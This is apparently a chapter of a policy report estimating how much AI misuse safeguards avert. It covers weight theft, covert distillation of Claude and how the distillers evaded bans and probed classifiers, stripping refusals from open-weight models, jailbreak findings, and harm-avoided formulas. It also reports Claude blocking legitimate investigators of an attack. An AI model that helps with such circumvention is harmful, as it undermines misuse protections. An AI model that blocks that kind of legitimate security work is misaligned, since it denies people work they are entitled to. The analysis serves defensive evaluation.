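Stein-Perlman objects that Anthropic's security standard excludes certain insiders from the threats it covers. If many employees can reach the weights, a hacker needs to take over only one of their accounts or computers, so a company exposed to its insiders is also exposed to many outsiders. Anthropic added the exclusion shortly before it had to meet the standard, and Stein-Perlman argues that it presumably did so because it could not meet the earlier version. He infers this motive from the timing, but an outsider can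 check the change by comparing the two texts. Two-party approval partly answers the objection, since one hijacked account should not be enough to reach the weights.

Anthropic responds to such doubts by citing its certifications, outside reviews and simulated attacks. It says it is still working on defences against more sophisticated insiders and does not claim "total assurance". Companies have good reason to keep some details secret, because a full description of their defences would help a thief. RAND accepts that AI companies can't responsibly publish everything, but argues that policymakers still need to understand how a company's measures translate into actual security.

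In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most leading developers are finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but says no company states this publicly. The estimate is informed opinion, and better evidence is hard to find.

Companies could share more about their security without helping thieves. AISI reports how long its experts took to jailbreak a model but leaves out the method. Similarly, an independent team could try to steal a company's weights and report how long it spent, what access it started with and whether it reached them. Several failed attempts by strong teams would be much better evidence of security than a list of controls, though one failed attempt would not prove that a system is secure.

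### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing any weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains another model on the answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to covert distillation by competitors, who gain access through fake accounts and stolen credentials. Limits on outgoing data can't stop this, because the copied text is what the company sells.

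In 2024, RAND listed distillation among its 38 methods, and most of its experts agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of industrial-scale distillation, saying they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. In June, Ofonagoro (2026) reported a further accusation in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

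In its September threat report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them. Alibaba's total is more than five times the 28 million reported in June.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
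| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek's total was less than a tenth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was about half of Alibaba's average. Anthropic gives no totals for SenseTime, which bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, or for MiniMax, which ran an access service through a shell company.

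Many of the exchanges had uses beyond supplying questions and answers for training. Zhipu used most of its traffic to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot secretly passed its customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept at least some for training. Several of the companies particularly wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps a model writes out before its answer, because a student model can learn more from those steps than from the answer alone.

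When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. Anthropic now shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and it has strengthened its classifiers for detecting extraction. One company tested more than 12,000 requests to find ways around such protections. The great majority failed, but the company used those that worked to launch a larger campaign.

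In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, support the general accusation and name six companies, five of which also appear in Anthropic's report. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' suggested defences, which include giving suspected copiers less detailed reasoning or a weaker model without telling them. A customer wrongly suspected of copying would then get worse answers without knowing why.

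*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who calls distillation a common technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's AI industry. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, a company that Anthropic accused three months later. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its product. Distillation is common, as Tian says, but Anthropic is complaining about covert access on a huge scale.

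### What a copied model inherits

Anthropic says its safeguards do not transfer when another company distils Claude. The classifiers stay on Anthropic's servers, and the new model's refusals depend on its own training. A responsible developer could add safeguards, but users can remove or ignore them if the developer releases the weights.

According to Anthropic's research, dangerous abilities can transfer to a model trained on copied exchanges even if those exchanges contain little about biology or hacking. The likely reason is that better general reasoning helps with nearly every task. If so, a rival could still use harmless answers to build a more dangerous model even if a classifier blocked every dangerous answer.

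Anthropic's report gives no figures for this effect, so it is hard to tell whether a distilled model gains a little dangerous ability or a lot. Either way, it is still a different model, whereas a thief with the weights has the original. Researchers could measure the effect by training two copies of one model, only one of them on Claude's answers, and testing both for dangerous abilities.

The methods a company used to build a model can also leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways this could happen, and a short conversation can be enough to reveal some of the methods. Someone who learns them still has to pay for the training, so copying a model this way is slower than stealing its weights.

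### How much harm weight security can avert

RAND observes that guarding copies of a model has no value once its weights are public. It also has little value once someone releases an equally capable open-weight model, which now tends to happen within months. Weight security therefore prevents harm mostly in the period before that release.

Suppose an equivalent open model will appear after *M* months, and security lowers the chance of theft by *r* in each month until then. A theft after *t* months would put the model in the wrong hands *M* − *t* months early. Adding up the possible months of theft, the average exposure that security prevents is about

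*r* × *M*² ÷ 2.

If *r* is 1% and *M* is six months, this comes to 0.18 months, or about five days. If *M* is 12 months, it is about 22 days. Doubling the lead quadruples the benefit because there is more time for a theft to happen and each theft does harm for longer. These figures are averages over a large chance that security makes no difference and a small chance that it prevents months of exposure. The harm from that exposure depends on the model and on whether the thief publishes it or keeps it.

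Distillation reduces this benefit by helping rivals catch up. If it shortens the lead from nine months to six, weight security prevents less than half as much exposure, even though the weights are just as safe as before.

Five days on average may still be well worth having, because securing weights does not require the company to refuse honest users' requests. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or closely related tasks, a modest share given that this work protects every other safeguard the company has. The benefit is greatest for a model far ahead of any open one, especially while defenders are using it to repair their software. If criminals had stolen and published Mythos Preview in April 2026, defenders would have lost their head start before most of the patches existed.

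## Attackers who switch to another model

Once an equally capable open-weight model exists, an attacker can ignore every safeguard on the closed one, not just the security around its weights. Other sources of help undermine safeguards less, but an attacker refused by one model can still try a different model, a textbook or a colleague. So a refusal reduces harm only to the extent that the attacker's next-best source of help is worse, slower, more expensive or riskier.

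Suppose a group has a 12% chance of finishing a dangerous project with the best model, 10% with the second-best and 6% with a search engine. If the best model refuses and the group switches to the second-best, its chance of success falls by two percentage points. An estimate based on an uplift trial that compared the best model with a search engine would put the reduction at six points. If a rival then releases an equally good model without safeguards, the refusal no longer reduces the group's chance of success, even though the first company's classifiers work as well as before.

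### Four kinds of substitute

The easiest switch is to another company's hosted model, which may take only a new account. FAR.AI needed about $58 in queries to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and found none for Claude Fable 5, so an attacker has good reason to try other companies' models. The covert platform in Anthropic's chikungunya case made this switch automatically for sensitive biology requests. But the second company can also monitor its users and change its safeguards. *BioTIER* (2026), which measures how well models refuse dangerous biology questions while answering harmless ones, tested four leading models in May and again on 2 July, and three of them had moved markedly in the ranking. An attacker with a year-long project therefore can't rely on a hosted model staying permissive.

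A company may also weaken its own safeguards by continuing to sell older models. Zhipu's employees turned to Claude Opus 4.6 when Fable 5's protections hindered them. In *BioTIER*, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4 generation are all in the long lower part of the ranking. An attacker who switches to an older model usually gets a less capable one. The company can remove this option without anyone else's cooperation, by retiring the old model or adding newer classifiers to it.

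Ordinary sources include search engines, textbooks and human experts. In 2024, RAND reported that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack, which suggests that ordinary sources were about as useful. The novices in the 2025 wet-lab trial also did roughly as well with the internet alone as with a model. For work done entirely on a computer, where models more than tripled novices' accuracy, a search engine is now a much poorer substitute. A human expert might be better than any model, but the attacker has to find one willing to help, and any who refuse may call the police.

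Open-weight models are the most serious of the four because nobody can withdraw them. An attacker can download one, run it on private computers and keep using it even if its developer later regrets the release. The protection that safeguards on closed models still provide therefore depends on how far behind the open models are.

### How far open-weight models lag

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking a new open-weight model's score and finding when the best closed models first reached it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

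Individual models can lag by more. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which came out in November 2025, five months before Kimi K2.6.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in cyber abilities separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The leading open model was GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert, it did about as well as the best closed models of February. AISI also ran it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer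 of them than short tasks.

The table adds two other estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the institute's work on the subject.

| Estimate | Abilities | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
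| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Open models seem to be further behind in cyber than in general ability. Based on AISI's two figures, the cyber gap seems to have narrowed, but Epoch's October figure is at the top of AISI's latest range, so it is unclear whether the gap has kept narrowing.

The general figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones. If so, a measured lag of four months could really be close to eight. The paper also notes that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often use outside hosts for the open models, and some hosts may run them badly. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly in its own tests, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

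### Kimi K3

A lag measured on past models can't show how soon open models will match an unusually large advance. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that its figures do not predict whether open models will match these jumps.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was an early test. Moonshot first offered it as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined it together and reported that it was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

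| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full code execution (of 41) | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome and tests how far it can develop an attack. K3 never achieved full code execution, the most severe result, which lets an attacker hijack the target. K3 did complete the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a path for the attacker, so completing the attack doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-defended company.

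The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the table does not show the choice an ordinary attacker faces. K3 attempted offensive work despite its own safeguards. An ordinary attacker would therefore choose between a stronger American model that may refuse and K3, which is weaker but probably won't.

The scores give a rough idea of how far a refusal sets an attacker back. An attacker who would have reached step 28.5 with an unguarded American model reaches only step 11 with GLM-5.2, a loss of 17.5 steps. With K3 available, the loss is 11.5 steps, about a third less. K3 therefore reduced the effect of the American companies' safeguards, even though the safeguards themselves had not weakened. These results are preliminary, come from a few tests and count steps rather than harm, but they are unusually direct evidence of substitution.

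K3 also shows that safeguards on the strongest models were still blocking access to something valuable in late July, more than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

### What switching costs the attacker

Open-weight models are often cheaper, so an attacker who switches may save money. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, cost $0.28, about 45 times less. These costs are based on the developers' advertised prices for hosted use. Attackers who want the privacy of running a large model themselves have to buy or rent suitable computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year, so an attacker with only a home computer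 may have to wait longer for the same capability than one with a data centre.

A model that lags behind the most capable ones can still help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received the updates. An attacker with that ability doesn't need to discover new flaws, as Mythos Preview can, because the fixes reveal flaws that users' browsers still have.

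Many open-weight models offer little resistance to begin with. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's short cyber tasks, but the refusals barely slowed the testing. The best open-weight model in *BioTIER*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, had a compliance score of 47.1%, and no open-weight model came close to the best closed models.

An attacker can also remove any remaining refusals. In a 2026 study, RAND researchers evaluated several open-weight models and tampered with them to remove their safeguards. Steph Guerra, who worked on the study, said in an interview that this was "pretty trivial and low-cost" and within reach of many capable actors. She also said the models' capabilities were quite comparable to those of the leading closed models. She didn't name the models or give prices, and her remarks don't establish how much skill the work took.

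Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit organisation, tested more than 130 models on requests that someone planning an attack might make, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 97 out of 100 for safety as released and about 3 after someone had stripped its safeguards. Every stripped model it tested failed. The tools for stripping safeguards are free, and the process can take minutes on a small model. In late September 2026, Hugging Face had more than 29,000 repositories of models advertised as uncensored or without safeguards. Many are probably variants of the same few models, but an attacker needs only one and doesn't have to know how to strip the safeguards.

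The test measured whether a model provides what the user asks for, not whether anyone could act on the answer. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model from 2024. Guerra similarly argues that in biology, getting information is only one small step towards an attack.

### Safeguards that survive a download

Since the developer can't monitor a downloaded model, any lasting protection has to be in the weights. Researchers call a safeguard tamper-resistant if it is expensive to remove. They usually measure this by training the model on harmful material and counting the steps until the dangerous behaviour returns. A safeguard that lasts 10,000 steps is better than one that lasts 100, but how much better depends on what each step costs and whether the attacker knows how to train a model.

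Training a model to refuse is a weak safeguard by this measure because the model still has the dangerous knowledge. Developers can instead filter the pretraining data so that the model never acquires that knowledge. An attacker then has to collect the missing material and train the model on it, which should take far more work than removing its refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models in *Deep Ignorance* and concluded that it builds tamper-resistant safeguards into them.

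The method has a serious gap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Many models can now search the web for such sources. A filtered model may search less well, as people do when they don't know a subject, but the review identifies no direct test of this in large models. It also finds that no tamper-resistant safeguard yet addresses models' use of outside sources.

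Filtering may work better for specialised models, whose dangerous knowledge can be easier to separate from the rest. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Developers typically release these models with open weights. The researchers compared performance on viral and non-viral proteins after filtering, then trained the models on the excluded data to measure how hard it would be to restore the lost ability. This difficulty is the right thing to measure, because someone who has the data can presumably restore the ability eventually. The researchers still describe robust protection of open-weight models as an unsolved problem.

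Filtering looks much less promising for hacking. Finding and repairing a flaw in a program takes most of the knowledge needed to exploit it, so removing that knowledge would probably also make a model worse at programming.

Some attackers can't yet train a model, so even modest tamper resistance is useful against them. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that this protection is fragile because AI agents increasingly do the engineering for their users. If agents can do all of it, tamper resistance will mostly increase what attackers spend on computing.

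Better methods also help only if developers adopt them. If nine open-weight developers filter their data and a tenth releases an equally capable model without filtering, attackers will use that model. Few developers seem close to adopting special precautions. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family followed all four evaluation practices the paper recommends for such models, and most followed none.

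### What a few months are worth

Suppose a company releases a model with strong safeguards in January, and someone releases an equally capable open-weight model in June. The safeguards keep that level of capability from attackers for about five months. After that, anyone the company refuses can download the open-weight model instead.

If the company releases a stronger model in April and the lag stays the same, its safeguards keep the new capabilities from attackers until open-weight models catch up in September. At any time, the company is withholding roughly the last five months of progress. But a capability threshold marks a fixed level of danger. Once open-weight models pass it, safeguards on closed models can no longer keep that capability out of reach, however well they protect more advanced ones.

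Anthropic's ASL-3 protections on Claude Opus 4, the first model to trigger them, may have delayed attackers for even less time. Opus 4, released in May 2025, scores 143.4 on Epoch AI's index. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B, released that July, scores 145.8. If the index were a good guide to biological ability, the protections would have kept Opus 4's level of help from attackers for only about two months. But the index measures general ability, and a model can score well overall while being much weaker at biology.

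Critics can fairly say that such a short delay prevents little. A patient attacker loses only the waiting time, while honest users face refusals throughout. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the investigators at Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Claude Opus and Fable, were blocked, and continued with open-weight models instead. An attacker refused for the same kind of request could have switched too.

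Delaying attackers may reduce harm because some may never attack, and others may face better defences when they do. As an invented example, suppose 50 groups would have used the January model before June, each with a 10% chance of success. Without safeguards, five would succeed on average. If all 50 wait until June, when an equally useful substitute is available, and nothing else changes, the safeguards only postpone five successful attacks. But if 15 groups give up or get caught in the meantime, and better defences cut the others' chance of success to 8%, an average of 2.8 succeed, so the delay prevents 2.2 successful attacks. The benefit depends on how many attackers drop out and how much defences improve.

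Defences are most likely to improve in cybersecurity, where AISI regards the delay as time for defenders to prepare. Epoch's Firefox result shows that defenders can waste this time if their fixes reach users too slowly. In biology, five months is little time to develop a vaccine or install better screening at companies that sell DNA, so delay alone probably helps less.

Some evidence suggests that not all attackers switch. Criminals in Anthropic's September report stole credentials to use Claude even though they could have downloaded open-weight models for free. Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence of terrorists or extremist groups using the models it studied, apart from one extremist chatbot. This evidence is weaker because private use of a downloaded model leaves few traces.

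Switching can also expose an attacker. Someone who probes several models and approaches several suppliers leaves signs that look harmless separately but suspicious together, according to a RAND report summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. If four companies each have an independent 10% chance of recognising the danger, the chance that at least one does is about 34%. Sharing what they saw could raise that chance, but the report says this would require a central system that no single organisation can provide. Switching to a privately run open-weight model adds almost no such exposure, but an attacker who wants to build a biological weapon must still buy materials from suppliers.

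The benefit of delay also depends on the attacker's resources. RAND (2026) expects that cutting off information and materials could stop a lone individual with little money or expertise, but well-funded groups and states would get around the restrictions. Against these attackers, it recommends measures that raise the cost of an attack or the chance of getting caught. A state can run the best open-weight model from the day of its release and employ experts in the meantime, so five months of refusals would hardly affect it. An isolated beginner may never find a suitable model, get it running or notice its mistakes.

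When an equally capable open-weight model appears, a company could reasonably relax refusals on its older model while continuing to monitor how people use it. Honest researchers could again get answers that the model had been refusing to give. The company could also still catch attackers who had not switched, a chance it would lose if refusals drove them to the open-weight model, whose use nobody can monitor.

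## From separate findings to an estimate of harm avoided

The harm a safeguard avoids is the harm that would have happened without it minus the harm that happens with it, with everything else the same, including the model, the attackers and the rival models on the market. Nobody can observe both cases, so researchers have to estimate the difference from separate findings about jailbreaks, uplift and substitution.

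An estimate of harm avoided depends on what the release is compared with. A company that releases a dangerous model and blocks most of its misuse has avoided harm compared with releasing the same model without safeguards, but it may still have added harm compared with releasing nothing.

### The share of added risk that a safeguard removes

An unguarded model raises an attacker's chance of success from p₀ to p₁. The part of this added risk that a safeguard removes depends on three shares:

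- *b*, the share of attackers whom the safeguard denies help (in the earlier uplift formula, *b* was the share who get past it)
- *d*, the share of those attackers who switch to a substitute
- *u*, the share of the original model's uplift that the substitute gives them

Once the safeguard is in place, a share 1 − *b* of attackers get past it and keep all the uplift. A share *bd* switch and get *u* of it. The rest get none. The average share of the uplift that remains is

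(1 − *b*) + *bdu* = 1 − *b*(1 − *du*),

so the safeguard removes *b*(1 − *du*) of the added risk.

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that a safeguard stops 90% of attackers and half of those switch to a substitute that gives 80% of the uplift. The safeguard then removes 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8), or 54%, of the added risk. If 1,000 groups each have a 1% chance of success without AI and 1.4% with the unguarded model, an average of ten succeed without AI and 14 with it. The safeguard prevents 54% of the four extra successes, which leaves 11.84 and lowers total risk by about 15%. Both percentages are correct, so a company that quotes one should say whether it refers to added risk or total risk.

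Now suppose that every attacker who fails to get help switches to a substitute that gives 90% of the uplift. The safeguard still stops nine attackers in ten, and a red team would report the same result as before, but the safeguard removes only 9% of the added risk and less than 3% of the total risk. Even a perfect safeguard would remove only 10% of the added risk, so the company would gain very little from a better classifier.

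AI companies have acknowledged this problem in their policies. In a framework passage quoted by Stein-Perlman, OpenAI warned that a rival's unguarded release could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements in that case if it said so publicly and stayed more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy in August 2025 made a similar allowance, because the extra risk from its own model would then be small.

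That reasoning is sound for one company but can go wrong when several companies use it. Two companies with equally capable, unguarded models could each correctly calculate that safeguarding only its own model would achieve almost nothing. If both added safeguards, they could remove most of the risk.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the number of attackers as fixed, so it leaves out deterrence. If 200 of the 1,000 groups abandon their plans because they expect to be caught, the other 800 together carry out an average of 9.5 successful attacks. The safeguard then prevents about 4.5 successful attacks instead of 2.2. Deterrence could prevent as many attacks as denial, though no public study measures it for AI safeguards.

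Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 90% chance of failing, only 35% of attackers will still have no help after ten attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because a novice may fail the same way each time and the company may ban the account or patch the weakness. Still, *b* has to cover the attacker's whole project, so a per-attempt figure from a red-team test can be far too high.

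The formula also gives every attacker equal weight. If the 10% who get through are the best organised and would have caused half of the added harm, stopping the other 90% can remove at most half of it. Any harm the safeguard causes by slowing defenders or researchers must be subtracted from the total.

### Attacks too rare to count

It would be simpler to skip the formula and count attacks, but this doesn't work for the mass-casualty attacks that most thresholds aim to prevent. If such attacks happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in five years is

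e^(−5λ).

If attacks occur independently at an average rate of 0.6 a year, or one every 20 months, the chance of seeing none in five years is about 5%. Five years without an attack therefore rule out only rates above about 0.6 a year, at 95% confidence. If there were also no attacks in the five years before the safeguard, comparing the two periods doesn't show whether the rate has changed.

For events this rare, the main alternative is to ask experts. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity on the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% if a set of protective measures was also in place. By this estimate, the measures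 would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of added risk, or about 89%.

That figure is the closest thing to a published estimate of harm avoided, but it doesn't apply to the safeguards that companies have today. The experts assumed that companies would protect their models against jailbreaks and be required to keep the weights of frontier models closed, and that major economies would make DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. Closed weights would take away the attacker's best substitute, so *du* would be much lower than it is today. Screening would stop some people whom no AI company had refused. Nobody can tell from the combined figure how much the jailbreak protections would achieve alone.

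The experts also underestimated how quickly AI would progress. Most expected that a model would not match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. This doesn't discredit the 89% figure, because a forecaster can be wrong about when an ability will arrive and still be right about its consequences, but it is a reason to treat the figure as informed opinion.

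If the experts' figures were right, it would take centuries to confirm them from actual outcomes. The chance of five years without such an epidemic is 94% at a risk of 1.25% a year, and 98% at 0.4%. Observers would need about 240 years without one to rule out the higher rate at 95% confidence.

Uplift trials give faster results, but those results don't translate directly into attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future repeat of the 2025 wet-lab trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double. These numbers would be consistent if, for example, people like the trial's participants account for a quarter of the existing risk, because multiplying that quarter by five and leaving the rest unchanged doubles the total. In that case, putting the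 laboratory result straight into p₁ would greatly overstate both the added risk and the harm avoided.

### What cybercrime can show

Cyberattacks are frequent enough to study statistically. Suppose that there are 10,000 attacks of some kind each year, that 1,000 succeed only because a model helped, and that a safeguard prevents half of those 1,000. The total would fall by 500, or 5%. Chance alone would change the count by only about 100 in a typical year, so researchers could see the drop if nothing else changed. But the number of attacks can easily change by more than 5% when a criminal group breaks up or someone discovers a serious flaw in a widely used program. Researchers therefore need to know which attackers used AI and what happened when a model refused to help.

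Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) conclude in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that safeguards are making it harder for beginners to use AI for cybercrime at scale, a finding they admit may seem surprising in a paper critical of the industry. They closely read a sample of 3,202 threads from a collection of more than 100 million posts on underground forums and chat channels. Early on, users reported success in jailbreaking the main chatbots. After late 2024, they complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many discussions then moved to open models that users could run themselves, which were slower and generally much worse.

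This is better evidence of the third grade (a change in what real attackers do) than the companies' reports, because the researchers had no safeguard of their own to defend. The findings also match the formula well. The safeguards denied many users help (*b*), and some switched to a substitute (*d*), which was worse (*u* below 1).

The harm avoided may still be small. The same study found that beginners got little out of AI coding tools and relied on ready-made scripts, which attackers could still use if a chatbot refused to write new ones. This finding suggests that p₁ − p₀ was small for beginners even without safeguards.

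Forum posts may also miss people who use AI successfully but keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that sellers of criminal tools would have advertised any real gains. That is a fair point about sellers but less convincing about everyone else. The study also leaves out state groups and serious organised crime.

### Comparisons before and after a safeguard

The most obvious comparison is between misuse before and after a company activates a safeguard. Hughes and colleagues mention a study that made a similar comparison for the release of ChatGPT and found that reports of abusive internet addresses and cryptocurrency scams rose afterwards. The rise may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT, since cryptocurrency prices, criminals' preferred methods and reporting habits also change.

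Threshold policies make this problem worse because companies usually activate new safeguards when they release a new model, as Anthropic did with ASL-3 and Claude Opus 4. Any rise in misuse that month could have happened because the stronger model attracted more attackers, and any fall because attackers stayed with older models that had weaker protections.

A new classifier blocks requests and also finds misuse that the company used to miss, so recorded misuse can rise while actual misuse falls. The company could correct for this by running the same detector over stored conversations from before and after the classifier was introduced, but that would leave out customers whose conversations the company doesn't keep.

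A comparison group would help account for the other changes. Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers covered only biological weapons at first, so chemical requests on the same model could have served as one. Suppose conversations in which users got harmful help fell from 200 to 120 per million in biology and from 100 to 90 per million in chemistry. Without the classifier, the biology rate would presumably also have fallen by a tenth, to 180. The classifier would then account for the drop from 180 to 120, a reduction of one-third. This estimate would be too high if the classifier led some attackers to switch from biology to chemistry.

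### The same model with and without safeguards

Bowen and colleagues propose that companies report test results from before and after they add safeguards. The main advantage is that both results come from the same model, which avoids the problem of comparing different models. A real attacker should get an amount of help between the two results. The result without safeguards approximates the maximum, and the result with safeguards is only a minimum because nobody can try every jailbreak. Testing with safeguards is useful even if the model has no dangerous ability, because it gives the company some idea of whether similar safeguards will work on a more dangerous successor.

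In early 2025, Google had published results only for the guarded version of Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic had tested dangerous abilities only on a "low-refusal" version of its models, without saying how often it refused. OpenAI's report on its o1 model covered both guarded and unguarded versions in detail. Government testers mostly saw guarded versions, perhaps because companies didn't give them the others. Bowen and colleagues want companies to give full results to approved government bodies and to publish at least whether a model crossed each threshold. A draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers would have required developers to compare risk with and without safeguards. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 did not explicitly require this.

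Such a comparison uses testers in a laboratory, so it supplies part of *b* and, if their tasks are realistic, part of p₁ − p₀. It gives no information about *d*, because the testers have to finish their tasks on the model they are given, while an attacker can stop using it.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, with weaker safeguards on Mythos 5. Comparing their misuse in the field wouldn't isolate the effect of the safeguards, though, because Anthropic lets only vetted partners use Mythos 5. If Anthropic found less misuse of Mythos 5, the vetting would be a much more likely reason than the weaker safeguards. Finding more misuse would be alarming, but the comparison would still be between two very different groups of users.

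### Strong and weak models from one company

Anthropic found that almost none of its reported misuse involved its best-guarded models, but this comparison also involves different groups of users. Even if Anthropic published misuse rates for each model, price would still affect the comparison, because cheaper models attract different customers.

Companies could deal with most of these problems by randomising. A company adding a classifier to an older model could switch it on for a random half of accounts in the first week and for the rest in the fifth. During the four weeks in between, the two halves would differ only in the classifier and in chance. The company would have to count misuse with a separate monitor, the same for both halves, because counting with the new classifier would detect more misuse in the half it protects. It would also need to put linked accounts in the same half, because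 an operator with accounts in both halves could use the unprotected ones.

No company should test safeguards against biological weapons this way on a model that may have crossed the threshold, because it would knowingly leave half of its users without a safeguard. For safeguards against cyber misuse on an older model, the delay would often be no longer than in an ordinary gradual rollout. The result would still cover only one company's platform. If misuse fell by 40% in the protected half, some attackers might have given up and others moved to a competitor.

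### A safety case for misuse safeguards

No single comparison is enough, so a developer has to combine several kinds of evidence, for example in a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, follows a British defence standard in defining a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The argument can be that a model lacks dangerous abilities or that safeguards adequately contain them.

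*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works out the second kind of argument for an imaginary developer. The developer must show that its model doesn't raise expected harm from novices above a set limit, such as a number of deaths a year. A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

The developer first has specialists write a representative set of harmful requests. Each red-teamer then tries to get answers as helpful as the unguarded model's. The developer records how many requests each person has completed after each hour of work, which gives a curve instead of a single pass or fail. Because banning red-teamers' accounts would interrupt the test, the developer instead adds the time they would lose to a ban. A different team measures that time by trying to get around the company's identity checks.

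The developer then puts the curve into an "uplift model", which calculates the expected harm per year:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

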